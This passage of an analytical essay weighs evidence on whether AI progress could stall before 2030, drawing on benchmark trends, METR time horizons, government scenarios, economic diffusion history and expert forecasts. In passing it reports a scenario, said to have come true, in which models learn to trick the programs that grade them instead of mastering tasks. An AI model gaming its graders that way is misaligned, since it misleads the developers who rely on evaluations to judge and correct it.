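*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects more broadly that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. A benchmark can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much, so the shape of a progress curve depends on the scale. This is a good reason to distrust any single chart that shows a wall or an explosion. It matters less for judging whether progress has stalled, because a ranking is enough to show whether new models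 are still better than old ones.

Other critics doubt that METR's tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a computer can score every task, that none involve other people or AI agents, and that few penalize mistakes. He also thinks METR timed too few people and recruited them from too narrow a circle. If those people all took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with task length.

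Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the 50% success rate used for time horizons is a low standard, because businesses need reliability. But in METR's data, a model's repeated attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, while METR's usual statistical model implies about 60%. A customer who knew which tasks a model could handle could therefore rely on it more than a 50% success rate suggests.

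The time horizon at 80% success was also rising. Marcus notes that its curve has the same general shape at a much lower level. The 80% horizon was 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, according to The Decoder, and about four hours for Mythos a few months later. METR changed its tasks in between, so the almost ninefold increase is only approximate. Mythos's result was still below the six hours that Todd had inferred from its score on the Epoch index in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. He had wanted to see a six-hour result as confirmation of an acceleration.

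### The Epoch index and other benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it depends less on the choice of tasks. Epoch AI gave GPT-4 a score of 126, o1 142, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. Between these releases the frontier rose by about 9 points a year, then 12, then 16.

This agrees well with the time horizons. According to Naam's November 2026 essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 16 points a year, the horizon would double every 3.75 months.

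Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared four measures with a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onward. Three of them, the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and a combination of mathematics tests, showed strong evidence of acceleration. A separate line for reasoning models fit the data best. These models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Because progress did not return to the old rate after the jump, it looks less like the temporary boost that Ge and colleagues expected.

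It is less clear whether progress accelerated again in 2026. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, though it thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was possible and relied partly on models the public has not seen. Infobae reports that Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7 times without the newest of those models. With public models alone, thezvi concedes, one could argue for a single step up at Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. Todd and Naam also point out that Anthropic had been behind on the index, so part of its acceleration was catching up.

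Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from settling whether progress sped up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. But even if progress only continued at a constant rate, that would still be far from a stall.

AI models have quickly reached high scores on individual benchmarks. On MMLU, a 2020 test of school and professional knowledge, the best score rose from 44% to 86% in two and a half years. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions published in November 2023, it rose from 39% to about 90% in two years. METR's tasks, first published in March 2025, were nearly too easy for the best model after just over a year. Once the best models score near a test's maximum, researchers learn more from how quickly they needed a new test than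 from the flat scores on the old one.

### Perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to coordinate a slowdown among AI companies, as Kahn reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average prediction error that scaling laws describe:

perplexity = e^(average error)

A model with an average error of 2.0 has a perplexity of 7.4, which means that its prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. If the error falls to 1.9, perplexity falls to 6.7. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which no model can reach on ordinary text.

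Perplexity avoids some of METR's difficulties as a test for flattening. Nobody has to time people or write longer tasks, and a company can use the same new text to score every base model it has trained. The comparison is fair only if none of the models saw the text in training. Because models divide text into tokens differently, the error must also be averaged over a unit that is the same for all of them.

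Perplexity has to flatten as it approaches its unavoidable minimum, even if the remaining small improvements bring important new abilities. It also measures only the base model, while much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which developers apply later. A company could therefore stop improving its base models and still release better products for some time. A flat perplexity series would support Ge and colleagues' view that base models have levelled off, but it would not show that AI as a whole had stalled.

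### Results on real work

When METR introduced its time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it wrote that AI capabilities were clearly rising fast in some sense, but that their connection with real-world impact was unclear. Naam partly addresses this by comparing benchmark results with records of how often AI systems succeeded at tasks that OpenAI and Google staff gave them. He puts the time horizon at an 80% success rate at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

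Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks and faults in the agents' tools. Even so, estimates from the Epoch index were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times too high, and six hours for Google, which is 41 times too high. METR had expected some gap, perhaps as much as tenfold, because specialists finish tasks in their own field much faster than the skilled but less specialised people it timed. The rest of the gap probably comes from the messiness of real work.

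A large but constant gap would not affect the rate of progress, so Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. Naam's evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. OpenAI gave a more positive account, reporting that agents completed far more of its long research tasks without help in October than in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

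Both could be right because they use different standards of success. The first two rows below are OpenAI's estimates. The other two are rough calculations from those estimates, assuming, as METR does, that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
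| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | About 50 minutes | About 130 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled every five months, only a little slower than METR's trend, while the implied 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months. The 80% result is fragile because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, but it is consistent with Naam's figure for October. A possible explanation is that agents learned to finish more of the long tasks, but many of their failures had causes that also affect short tasks, such as unclear instructions or poor judgement.

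Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing software that serves models to users. These percentages may understate progress, since researchers probably give agents harder work as the agents improve.

METR's November tests showed a similar weakness in judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

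Two other tests from the same month show how far AI still is from handling ordinary jobs. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives models up to eight hours for assignments such as searching about 2,000 files for the facts behind a company takeover. The best model completed 12% of the work, and nearly all models scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. ShellBench tests personal errands with emails, calendars and receipts. The leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts, and even GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all three of its tries on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. These low scores don't show that progress is slowing, since GPQA and METR's tasks were also hard for AI when they were new.

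A METR experiment from the summer compares two generations of models on real research. Volunteers in a public contest had cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to cut it further. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no gains that survived checking. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, made gains of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People needed about $2,500 of work for each 1%, so the newer models were useful but not yet impressive.

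### Stanford's AI100 report

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. In its third report, published in November 2026, the panel attributed the main advances since 2021 to building AI with ever more data and computing power. It thought this approach was reaching its limits because new high-quality data were running short and frontier models cost too much to train. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, also quotes the panel's verdict that "AI is not yet paying its way", since the benefits did not show up in economic statistics or companies' returns.

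The panel expected progress to continue through better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. That is compatible with the measurements, which measure how fast models improve but not which method improved them. The panel's economic judgement is stronger evidence for the stagnation scenario, because a technology that improves quickly but earns too little could lose its funding. The panel also warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

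### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The most impressive results of the autumn were in mathematics. On 20 November, news broke that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how closely the prime numbers follow their average distribution. Many mathematicians consider it the greatest unsolved problem in their field.

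| Result | Role of AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | An unreleased Anthropic model produced the proof with Alpöge | A claim until other mathematicians confirm it |
| A Navier–Stokes problem | An OpenAI model produced the proof | Announced in September, with checking unfinished later that autumn |
| A problem open for 87 years | AI helped mathematicians | Settled, according to Rodriguez |

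Famous problems attract many false proofs, and specialists can take months to check a long proof. If the Riemann proof holds up, AI will have gone from solving school competition problems to proving the Riemann hypothesis in about 16 months. The proof will be much weaker evidence of progress if it contains a gap that nobody can repair.

Even then, it would not show that AI was improving equally fast at everything. Proving theorems is an ideal task for current training methods because a computer can check a formal proof. It is also not known how many other problems the models tried and failed to solve. Kahn describes a common inference that a system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could probably also greatly improve AI models. This is plausible for the mathematical side of AI research, but many ideas for new models can be tested only in expensive training runs.

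### How recent a bend could be

Time horizons, the Epoch index and the mathematics results have different weaknesses, but AI could have stalled before the autumn of 2026 only if all three were badly misleading. They share a bias towards work with answers that a computer or an expert can check. OpenAI's internal data partly correct for this bias and also show improvement up to October. However, they show that AI could do much less for its users than its benchmark scores suggest, and that its reliability may be improving slowly enough to delay its effect on the economy.

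An abrupt stop would show up quickly. If horizons normally double every four months and the best models stop improving, their horizons will be a quarter of the trend after eight months. A gradual slowdown would take longer to detect. If the longest horizons in December 2026 were already at 10% of some ceiling, the best models would not fall to half of the exponential trend until January 2028.

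## What would a stall before 2030 look like, and how likely is it?

If AI stalled before 2030, people would still have systems at least as capable as those of late 2026, and companies would spend decades finding uses for them. A stall that soon is unlikely, with a probability of perhaps one in ten. The major surveys don't include a direct question about it, so any estimate has to rest on experts' answers to related questions and on AI's history.

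### The OECD's stall and slowdown

The OECD, which advises the governments of mostly rich countries, has published the most detailed official description of a stall. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four possible futures: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It draws on interviews with nine specialists and information available up to October 2025.

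In "Progress Stalls", the best AI systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025, although they are easier to use and more products include them. They can quickly do some tasks that take a person hours, but they need detailed instructions and someone to check the result. They still make up facts and lose track of long tasks, and they can't learn new skills on the job. Robots handle only simple work in controlled places, unless engineers train and test them at length for more complicated settings.

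Hobbs and colleagues list several possible causes of a stall. Bigger models and more reasoning training could stop producing gains, developers could run out of data or computing power, or investors could withdraw. Public caution or government policy could also halt development. But they also give two reasons to doubt a complete stall, which make a slowdown more likely. Researchers will probably find at least some better algorithms in five years, and even disappointing increases in scale should bring small improvements.

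The scenario has two variants, and in each, one ability improves while the others don't. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", systems get better at problems such as mathematics and programming but can't combine tasks to reach a larger goal. In "Simple AI Agents", they learn to monitor their own work well enough to run simple errands on a computer. By late 2026, AI had already made much of the progress described in the first variant.

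"Progress Slows" is a milder future. By 2030, AI can do well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days, and it makes up facts much less often. Hobbs and colleagues assume that each doubling of the time horizon takes 30% longer than the one before. For software, the first doubling takes 7 months, the second 9.1 and the third 11.8. After t months, the horizon h is:

h = h₀ · (1 + 0.3t/7)^2.64

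This is power-law growth, which is much slower than exponential growth in the long run. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, the horizon would reach about 60 hours by mid-2030, compared with about 700 hours if it doubled every seven months.

A plateau in AI progress would resemble the history of airliner speeds, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases steeply near the speed of sound. A slowdown would be more like the history of antibiotic discovery. Researchers found many new antibiotics between the 1940s and the 1960s, but discoveries became rarer as they used up what their existing methods could easily find.

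Antibiotics are the better comparison for AI, because AI has no known barrier as definite as the speed of sound. But aviation shows what can happen after a stall. Flying changed the world mostly after airliners stopped getting faster. Airlines carried roughly 100 million passengers in 1960 and more than 4 billion in 2024, in aircraft that flew no faster.

### The British and Brussels scenarios

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes five futures, none of which is a stall. It rates AI capability in each from 1 to 5, and even a 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The two futures rated 1, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", are slowdowns that begin after 2028.

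In Slow Burn, developers run short of computing power and of good data on specialised work, and current model designs reach their limits. AI writes nearly all code and matches a competent human assistant at well-defined tasks, but skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. A market correction in 2028 destroys many start-ups and slows British growth without causing a recession. Public opposition and worries about legal liability keep organisations from giving AI much freedom to act, so it adds little to the economy.

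Open Frontier's AI is almost as capable as the other scenario's, and the two futures differ because of who has AI and what they let it do. Geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains, which limits computing power and causes the slowdown. Open-weight models nearly catch up with the best closed ones, businesses adopt the cheaper models, and many more people lose their jobs. Criminals can use the same models, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders.

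The "Plateau" scenario in *The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes an earlier and harder stop. It begins in mid-2025. Developers run out of good data, and models learn to trick the programs that grade them instead of mastering their tasks. By late 2026, a trade war and nervous investors have also made it hard to fund larger models, and developers turn to small, cheap ones that run on phones. In 2027 the leading company, the fictional FrontierAI, makes a last attempt with five times the computation used for any public model.

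The scenario has two endings. In "A bright winter", the new model is only slightly better and AI shares crash. AI stops surprising people, and by 2029 they see it as just another tool. In "Decentralised mayhem", the gamble succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards. The second ending isn't really a plateau, since it depends on a breakthrough.

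The scenario correctly predicted that coding agents would become routine and that models would game their graders. It was wrong about money and capability in 2026, when the industry borrowed more than ever and its models kept improving. CFG also considers futures without disruption unlikely, because even wide adoption of existing AI would change how people work.

### Which ceilings has AI passed?

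The OECD's stall scenario is specific enough to test. Hobbs and colleagues took 50% time horizons for seven kinds of task from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) and assumed that AI would level off at twice those values. The published ceilings are rounded down, so they are slightly less than double.

| Kind of task | Horizon in 2025 | OECD ceiling | Position in late 2026 |
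|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 4 hours | Passed |
| Using a computer's screen and mouse | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes | Almost certainly passed |
| Competition mathematics | 119 minutes | 3 hours | Probably passed |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 4 minutes | Probably passed |
| Graduate-level science questions | 741 minutes | 1 day | Untestable, because the benchmark is saturated |
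| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes | May still stand |
| Driving without human intervention | 93 minutes | 3 hours | May still stand |

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, passed the OECD's software ceiling before the OECD published it. Its horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, more than double the starting value of 2 hours and 17 minutes, which was GPT-5's horizon on the same scale. METR later changed its tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon to about three hours and would raise the ceiling to about six or seven. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that too, with 12 hours in February 2026.

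By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached a software horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week. On the OECD's slowdown path, horizons would not reach that length until the middle of 2029. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks twice, but those changes can't easily explain a gap of almost three years.

Computer use needs an indirect test, because the newer results are overall scores rather than time horizons. METR's method for such cases assumes that the odds of success fall by the same proportion each time a task doubles in length. If a system completes a share p of tasks that take people a time t, its horizon is roughly:

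h = t · 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / 0.6)

The number 0.6 is the average steepness that METR found on its own software tasks. According to Epoch AI, people took a median of about 112 seconds on the tasks in OSWorld, the main benchmark for computer use. People completed only 72% of the tasks, so METR divides the time by that success rate to allow for the difficulty, which gives 2.6 minutes. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that the best agents exceeded 85% on a revised version of OSWorld by July 2026. Their horizon was therefore about 19 minutes.

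A harder benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), gives almost the same estimate. Its tasks take a median of 1.6 hours, and the best agent completed 20.6% of them, which implies a horizon of about 20 minutes. The close agreement is partly luck, since both calculations use one typical length for tasks that vary widely. But the true horizon would have to be about a sixth of these estimates for the OECD's ceiling to hold.

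This sixfold increase may have been easier to achieve than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian found that among METR's software tasks, 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. If the same is true of computer use, a modest improvement would have been enough to break the ceiling, and the next sixfold increase will be harder.

The evidence is thinner for the other ceilings. AI has helped mathematicians solve research problems that had been open for decades, but nobody has converted that into a success rate for tasks of a given length. Many OSWorld 2.0 tasks involve websites, so AI has probably passed the web ceiling too. The driving ceiling is the most likely to remain. METR based its driving figure on Tesla's driver-assistance system and found a doubling time of about 20 months. At that rate, AI would reach the OECD's ceiling in early 2027. Waymo's taxis already drive without a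 person at the wheel, but only within chosen areas.

These tests rule out a general stall at the 2025 level, at least for computer work, but not a later stall. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau.

### What a later stall would preserve

The later a stall comes, the more capable AI will be when progress stops. If the best 50% horizon is 40 hours at the end of 2026 and keeps doubling every four months, a stall at the end of 2027 would leave it at 320 hours, or about two months of full-time work. If it doubles every seven months instead, it would reach about 130 hours, or three weeks.

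The longer a task is and the more reliably AI must complete it, the later AI will be able to do it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents, extrapolated two trends in METR's data to estimate when AI will complete long software tasks with an 80% success rate. The estimates are between September 2028 and August 2030 for tasks that take a person a month, and between January 2030 and August 2032 for tasks that take a year. If those trends hold until progress stalls, people would probably still be directing AI through software projects week by week after a stall in 2028. AI might be able to complete many of those projects alone if the stall came in 2032.

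These are benchmark tasks, and AI does much worse at ordinary work. The agents in OSWorld 2.0 could use a mouse and write code, but they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. The best agent earned 54.8% of the available partial credit but finished only about a fifth of the tasks. The OECD describes a stalled AI as one that needs human context and review. That still fits much of the AI in use in late 2026, although AI has exceeded the OECD's numerical ceilings. In a stall, the agents' faults would persist unless people designed products and jobs around them.

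### How an unchanged technology changes the economy

AI would keep changing the world even if it stopped improving, because most organisations have barely begun to use it. Economists usually illustrate the delay between a technology's arrival and its widespread use with electricity. Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until the early 1920s.

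The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer". A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work required and stop one without stopping the rest. They could also build lighter factories on a single floor. But an owner whose old building was still sound had good reason to put off building a new one.

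Computers had a similar delay. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as the Solow paradox. American productivity growth recovered in the mid-1990s, after companies had spent years reorganising around computers. Reorganising cost money straight away, while the benefits came later, so measured productivity could fall before it rose.

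Electricity is a better precedent for a stall than computing. Computers became far faster and cheaper between 1987 and 1996, so some of the delayed boom came from better machines rather than better use of old ones. Electric motors improved too, but David's explanation depends mainly on the redesign of factories, which could have continued with existing motors.

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will also take decades to transform the economy. By "normal" they mean that it resembles electricity or the internet, both of which had large effects. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slower adaptation of people and institutions. Adaptation has to be slow where mistakes can kill. They cite a tool that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis,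 a dangerous reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the number of users is a poor measure of how much people use AI. In a 2024 survey, 40% of American adults said they used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. On their account, people outside the AI industry might take years to notice a stall, because new products based on existing models would keep appearing.

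The strongest objection is that AI spreads faster than electricity did, because anyone with a phone can use it without rebuilding anything. According to GO-Science, ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. Companies are adopting AI more slowly. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported Census Bureau data showing that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, half of all firms would be using AI by about 2031. Adoption may speed up before then, but a firm can count as a user even if only a few employees use AI to write emails.

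Large companies are further ahead. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of all firms reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit. These results are consistent with both the early stage of the Solow paradox and a disappointing technology.

### How much is existing AI worth?

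Economists disagree by a factor of about ten over how much AI will raise productivity. In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), Daron Acemoglu used a simple rule: the gain in total factor productivity is the share of the economy's tasks that AI improves, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that using it would be profitable for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average saving of 14.4%, the calculation is:

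0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

That is a total gain of about 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu thought this was probably too high, because early experiments had tested AI on tasks that were easy to learn, so he lowered it to 0.53%.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same framework in a paper from the same year, "AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?", but read the evidence on each input more optimistically. They estimated gains of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68, which is slightly more in one year than Acemoglu's estimate for ten. Their second method, a comparison with the spread of electricity and of computers, gave 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

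Most of the disagreement is over what share of tasks AI will improve at a reasonable cost. If that share were 20% instead of Acemoglu's 4.6%, and the saving on each task were 30%, his formula would give a gain of 6% over the decade. Both papers relied on evidence about models from before 2024. A stall that began in 2027 would leave companies with much better models, so Acemoglu's figure is probably too low for that case, though his doubts about difficult tasks still apply.

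Even the higher estimate would not amount to a Singularity. An extra 0.68 percentage points of growth a year would raise output by about 7% in ten years. It would also nearly double the recent growth rate of American total factor productivity, so the decade would look more like the computer boom than like stagnation. With Acemoglu's figure, few people would notice any change in the national statistics.

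### What forecasters have been asked

None of the three sets of scenarios includes a usable probability of a stall. GO-Science left likelihoods out of its report, and Hobbs and colleagues did not assign any. Most of the specialists they consulted expected AI in 2030 to match either the slowdown scenario or the one in which rapid progress continues, though some considered a stall plausible.

Other groups do publish numbers. AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at the main AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly polls a panel of AI experts, and the website Metaculus combines predictions from volunteers. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has also given a probability.

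| Forecast | Who answered | What they predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Unaided machines outperform people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| FRI, 2025 | More than 300 experts | "Slow progress" best describes AI at the end of 2030 | 28% |
| FRI, April–May 2026 | The same institute's expert panel | Most panellists will agree that AGI exists before 2100 | 80% |
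| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | Date of the first general AI system | Median of October 2032 |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | One person | AGI by the end of the decade | 50% |

Most of these answers concern AGI, and "no AGI by 2030" is a much weaker claim than "a stall by 2030". With a median of October 2032, Metaculus forecasters think AGI will more likely than not arrive after 2030, but they could still expect steady progress until then. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, but he expected researchers to solve the remaining problems one by one, including the lack of continual learning.

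In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That doesn't mean they expected a stall, since they could also have expected better methods to arrive in time to keep progress going.

Forecasts of general AI depend on how it is defined. To count as general on Metaculus, a single system has to pass a demanding Turing test and assemble a complicated model car, among other things. A system that did all office work perfectly but couldn't control a robot would fail. AI Impacts asked two groups of researchers similar-sounding questions, and the median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

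AI Impacts also told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their answers don't account for war, a long pause or, probably, a severe financial crash, any of which could stop progress.

### The chance of a stall by 2030

FRI's slow-progress scenario is the closest thing to a question about a stall. In it, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant that can automate basic research tasks, produce mediocre creative work and do fairly standard jobs in homes and factories. On average, the experts gave this scenario a 28% chance, moderate progress 49% and rapid progress 23%. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers and compresses years of research into days or weeks.

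The 28% is probably too high as an estimate of an early stall, because the slow scenario includes years of gradual improvement. Robots that do standard work in ordinary homes, for example, would be an advance on 2025. But the figure could leave out a later stall, because if AI improved quickly until 2028 and then stopped, the panel might well describe the result as moderate progress. The experts also answered before the rapid gains of 2026.

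AI's history offers a rough alternative. The best systems have improved every year since 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, which makes 14 years in a row from 2013 to 2026. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events with little history, estimates the chance that a run of n years will continue for another m years:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

For the three years from 2027 to 2029, this gives a 15/18, or 83%, chance of no stall and a 17% chance that one begins. Counting from 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, raises the chance of a stall to 37.5%, because four years without a stall are much weaker evidence than fourteen. The formula treats every year alike and does not account for chips, data or money.

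The state of AI in late 2026 is a reason to put the probability below 17%. Capabilities were still rising quickly, METR had found no major bottleneck for the coming year at Anthropic, and AI was contributing to its own development. The rising cost of progress is a reason not to go much lower. An estimate of 10% fits this evidence, though 5% or 20% would also be defensible. A slowdown is considerably more likely than a stall, since it requires only that some input grow more slowly than before.

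### The chance of "never"

Surveys say least about whether the Singularity will never come. FRI's 2026 question is the nearest, because an 80% chance of agreement that AGI exists before 2100 leaves 20% for no such agreement. If AGI does come by then, the median expert expects it in 2050. Multiplying 80% by one half gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, another 40% between 2050 and 2100, and 20% for later or never. (This is approximate, because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.)

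The last 20% covers several different futures. AGI might arrive in 2110, a war might destroy the industry that would have built it, or governments might successfully ban it. AGI might also exist without the panel agreeing that it does, since FRI's definition requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. On these experts' figures, the probability of a permanent stall is therefore below 20%. It is also separate from the probability of a stall before 2030, since researchers would have seventy years to overcome one.

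## Which indicators would tell a stall from an imminent breakthrough?

The most informative indicator at the end of 2026 is whether AI's growing role in AI research makes new models improve faster. In a stall, companies could hand more and more research to AI without speeding up progress. Before a breakthrough, each new model would help researchers build the next one sooner. Investment, productivity and the reception of new products get more attention, but they could look similar in both cases for years.

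### What makes an indicator useful

A useful indicator takes different values in a stall and before a breakthrough. An observation that is about equally probable in both has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no help in distinguishing them. Spending on data centres has this weakness, because rapid growth can reasonably be read as a sign of either. The software engineer Steve Newman (2025), in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, counts it as a sign that AGI may be close, because it shows how confident the largest companies are. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a forum post from late 2025, argues that if language models were about to become AGI, better algorithms should be reducing the need for computing power, so rising spending looks more like a bubble.

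An indicator also has to change early. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s. They recommend following several imperfect measures in real time and consider the automation of AI research the most relevant to rapid gains.

A good indicator should also be hard for people with a stake in the result to manipulate, and hard to get wrong by accident. Surveys of AI companies' staff do badly on this standard. In October, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one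 person's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

Even people with nothing to gain misjudge their own productivity. AI tools slowed programmers down in METR's 2025 experiment, but the programmers believed afterwards that the tools had saved them 20% of their time, according to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Economists had predicted savings of 39%, and machine-learning specialists had predicted 38%.

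An indicator becomes easier to manipulate once rules depend on it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes common limits, based partly on perplexity, that AI companies would not cross until they could monitor their models better. A company close to the limit could get a safer-looking result by testing its model on harder text. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend independent tests with secret questions.

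They also want governments to decide in advance which observations would make them revise their plans. Two of their examples are AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. Writing such triggers down makes it harder for a government to claim afterwards that the event didn't matter.

### Newman's slow and fast scenarios

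In early 2025, Newman compared the slowest and fastest paths to AGI that he could defend. He defined AGI as AI that could cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. His slow scenario excluded wars, other catastrophes and deliberate pauses.

In the slow scenario, larger models bring only modest gains because good data are scarce and the cost is hard to justify. Reasoning models keep breaking records, but only on self-contained problems with clear answers. The benefit is limited because such problems make up only part of most jobs. If AI does a share f of a job instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the job goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. When f is one half, the speed only doubles. In Newman's scenario, AI doubles the speed of AI researchers' work. Major breakthroughs come only every few years, and commentators still announce "the Year of the Agent"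 well past 2030. By 2035, AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone but has not overturned the general order of things.

In the fast scenario, AI generates its own training data, so companies can use computing power in place of human text and researchers. AI tools do most of the work of designing and running experiments. Breakthroughs let models keep useful notes, learn on the job and deal with messy problems. Even then, Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028.

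Newman's indicators distinguish fast AI progress from slow progress, and AI improves in both scenarios. A poor result is therefore evidence against AGI in the next few years, but it does not show that AI has stalled. If the fast scenario was right, Newman expected major progress on many of the indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

Several of Newman's conditions have been met, at least inside AI companies. He expected people to use AI for longer and longer tasks and to find it worth the cost. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI's researchers each ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day in October, 11 times as much as in May. In a survey described in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing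 power to keep these agents for three months. In response to a separate question about staff, the median was 40% of the team. Spending on data centres, another of Newman's conditions, has also kept growing rapidly.

Progress in reasoning went well beyond the benchmarks Newman named. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when, in 2026, an improved model began solving them one after another. He also wanted to see a larger model that was better at almost everything, preferably before the end of 2025. This came late, because GPT-4.5 disappointed users in February 2025 and OpenAI's basic text prediction did not improve substantially until 2026.

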